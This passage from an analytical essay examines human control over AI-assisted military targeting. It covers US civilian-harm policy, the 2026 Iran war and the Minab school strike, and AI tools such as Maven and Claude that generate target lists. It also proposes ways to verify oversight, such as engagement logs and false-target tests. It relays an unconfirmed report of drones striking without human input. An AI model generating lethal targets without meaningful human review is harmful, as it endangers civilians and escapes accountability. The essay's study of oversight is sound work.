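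The United States loosened its rules on air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. In 2019 the UN counted 700 civilian deaths from air strikes, most of which it attributed to international forces.

### The American civilian-harm programme

McChrystal's order applied to one war, and nobody at the Pentagon was responsible for applying its lesson to the next. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a study led by a Harvard researcher with the support of McChrystal and General David Petraeus, found that no person or organisation in the Defense Department was responsible for assessing the issue of civilian casualties as a whole.

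Jim Mattis, Donald Trump's first defense secretary, ordered a review of civilian casualties in 2017, and his successor Mark Esper continued the work. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, but The New York Times showed that the man it had targeted was an aid worker, and then published a wider investigation of American air strikes. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan, which the Pentagon released that August. Under the plan, the Pentagon placed specialists in military commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study past mistakes. Congress wrote the center into law in December 2022.

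The timing and Austin's response make this a stronger example of outside influence on American military rules than any on record for autonomous weapons. Journalists showed that the military had been wrong about particular strikes, and officials who had already been reviewing the problem had a plan to offer.

After Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, he gutted the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm, effectively dissolved the centre and removed the top military lawyers, according to Just Security's opinion piece *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos* (2026). The law behind the centre evidently didn't stop him. Congress can require an office to exist, but a secretary can still leave it with too few people to do the work.

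On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 168 civilians, over 100 of them younger than 12, according to Just Security. The school stood beside a military site and was clearly labelled as a school on maps, but The New York Times reported that outdated intelligence had probably led planners to misidentify it.

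Nobody has shown that software chose the school in Minab, so the strike is not proof of what AI does to targeting. Nor has anyone shown that the old civilian-harm staff would have caught the error, though they were there to improve work such as checking whether a database still describes a building correctly. After the strike, 46 senators and 121 members of the House demanded answers from the Pentagon about its investigation. Just Security wrote that spring that they had received no meaningful response.

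### Practice in 2026

The pace of the war in Iran made time the central problem. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and more than 13,000 over the whole war, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Commanders can use the Maven Smart System and Claude to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

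A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that to check each one, because many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war. According to Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle*, analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strikes and commanders decide. Even if they do, the reviews may be very short. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

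The law doesn't settle how much time is enough. It holds commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in targeting, CNN reported. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would put software like Maven under rules closer to those for weapons.

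The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Officials approved the revised text in April 2026, and Bloomberg obtained it and reported on it in June. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes its description of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to current systems that keep a human in the loop. Wondrasek concludes that people will now monitor strikes instead of starting them.

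That reading may go too far. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which recounts Bloomberg's report, says AI could start certain targeting steps under a person's supervision. Such a step might be redirecting a drone to take another picture, which is very different from launching a missile. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools don't autonomously select and strike targets. The doctrine also includes a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". But the only public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check which actions the new text covers.

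The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could turn such general language into daily routine, since a new headquarters has to write procedures and train people. Its approved mission, which Vincent quotes, is about integrating the force with industry to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, and the wording does not mention human control. Project leaders promised the services instructions on careers in robotics by 4 December and plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January. Senators could ask the nominee how many drones one operator may supervise and how much time an operator should have to stop an attack.

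In Ukraine, what operators do depends largely on jamming. Many drones there have software that takes over near the end of the flight. The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the radio link fails. Because a person has still chosen the target, such a drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. But once the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

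The evidence that Ukrainian drones choose their own targets is much weaker. Wondrasek relays a report that a small swarm near Chasiv Yar switched to a "Terminator mode" around mid-2024 and struck targets without human input. Kyiv denies fielding such systems, and nobody has publicly confirmed the attack. The Ukrainian army has strong reasons to use any drone that can get through jamming, but also to avoid drones that might attack its own troops.

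### Why outsiders can see the weapon but not the control

Outsiders can photograph a drone or its wreckage. But even if they know that a person approved the target, they can't tell how long that person had to decide, what appeared on the screen or what the commander had ordered. A strike causes the same damage whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it in 20 seconds.

Militaries also have good reasons to keep this information secret. An enemy who knew how long an operator has to veto a shot could send decoys faster than that. But secrecy also protects a military that has stopped paying attention to its own rule. It prevents a careful military from proving that it is careful, so outsiders tend to judge by reputation.

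The Afghan case was different because commanders had promised to reduce the harm itself, and UN staff could count it. But the number of deaths is a poor measure of human control, because it depends on luck and the accuracy of the intelligence as well as on how careful the operator is.

### Ways to check

Engagement logs would give the most direct evidence. A useful log would record what the software recommended, what the operator saw, how long the operator looked and what they decided. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep such records for each attack and, at the time, give outsiders a short code computed from the record. An investigator who was later shown the record could compute the code again, and a different result would reveal tampering. The military would not have to publish its secrets, but the check would work only if the state agreed to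 open the record and had recorded the facts honestly.

Logs are also easy to misread. Suppose 10% of the software's proposals are wrong, and a careful operator rejects four in five of those while accepting all the correct ones. That operator approves 92% of proposals, compared with 100% for one who never looks. If only 1% of proposals are wrong, the careful operator approves 99.2%, and the two are hard to tell apart. Armies could get a better measure by inserting known false targets into exercises and counting how many the crews catch.

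Some designs would make operators think before they see the machine's answer. According to Wondrasek, Eli Talbert proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, requiring a one-sentence reason, and keeping the analyst who finds a target separate from the commander who authorises the attack. A hurried analyst could paste in the same reason every time, but a log would show the repetition. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human. He points out that British legal advisers consider whether a strike would be lawful, while policy advisers consider whether it would be wise, which may depend on factors not recorded in any database.

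Incident reports would help armies learn from mistakes that killed nobody. Patriot crews reportedly came close to shooting down friendly aircraft in 1991, twelve years before the deaths in Iraq, and the Army went on to trust the automatic mode more. Civil aviation has long protected crews who report their own errors. A military reporting system would need similar protection, since an operator who expects punishment will keep quiet. It would also need a reader outside the unit, such as a parliamentary committee with security clearance. The Senate committee's draft would create a register of this kind, but if the Pentagon alone decided what counted as a near miss, Congress might hear about very few.

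Inspectors could attend tests before a weapon enters service. They would learn more by watching ordinary crews handle confusing situations at realistic speed than by checking whether the weapon has an off switch. Allies are the most likely inspectors because they already share secrets and may have to fight alongside the weapon. But an inspection is out of date after the next software update, and rivals would hardly ever allow inspections.

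Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) goes further than any of this, calling on states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they can ensure, among other things, that the speed and scale stay within what people can mentally handle. This identifies the right problem, but states would still need a way to measure it, and militaries that consider the software an advantage are unlikely to stop using it while others continue.

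Independent investigation comes too late for the victims, but it can identify causes that a military would rather not discuss. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado looked beyond the officer who fired. The factors it listed included the Patriot's classification criteria, its firing doctrine and the crew's training, as well as a fault in the British aircraft's own identification equipment. The investigators were not part of the force that had fired, and the United States had reason to cooperate with a close ally that had lost two airmen. The Pentagon is investigating its own strike in Minab, where the families have no such ally.
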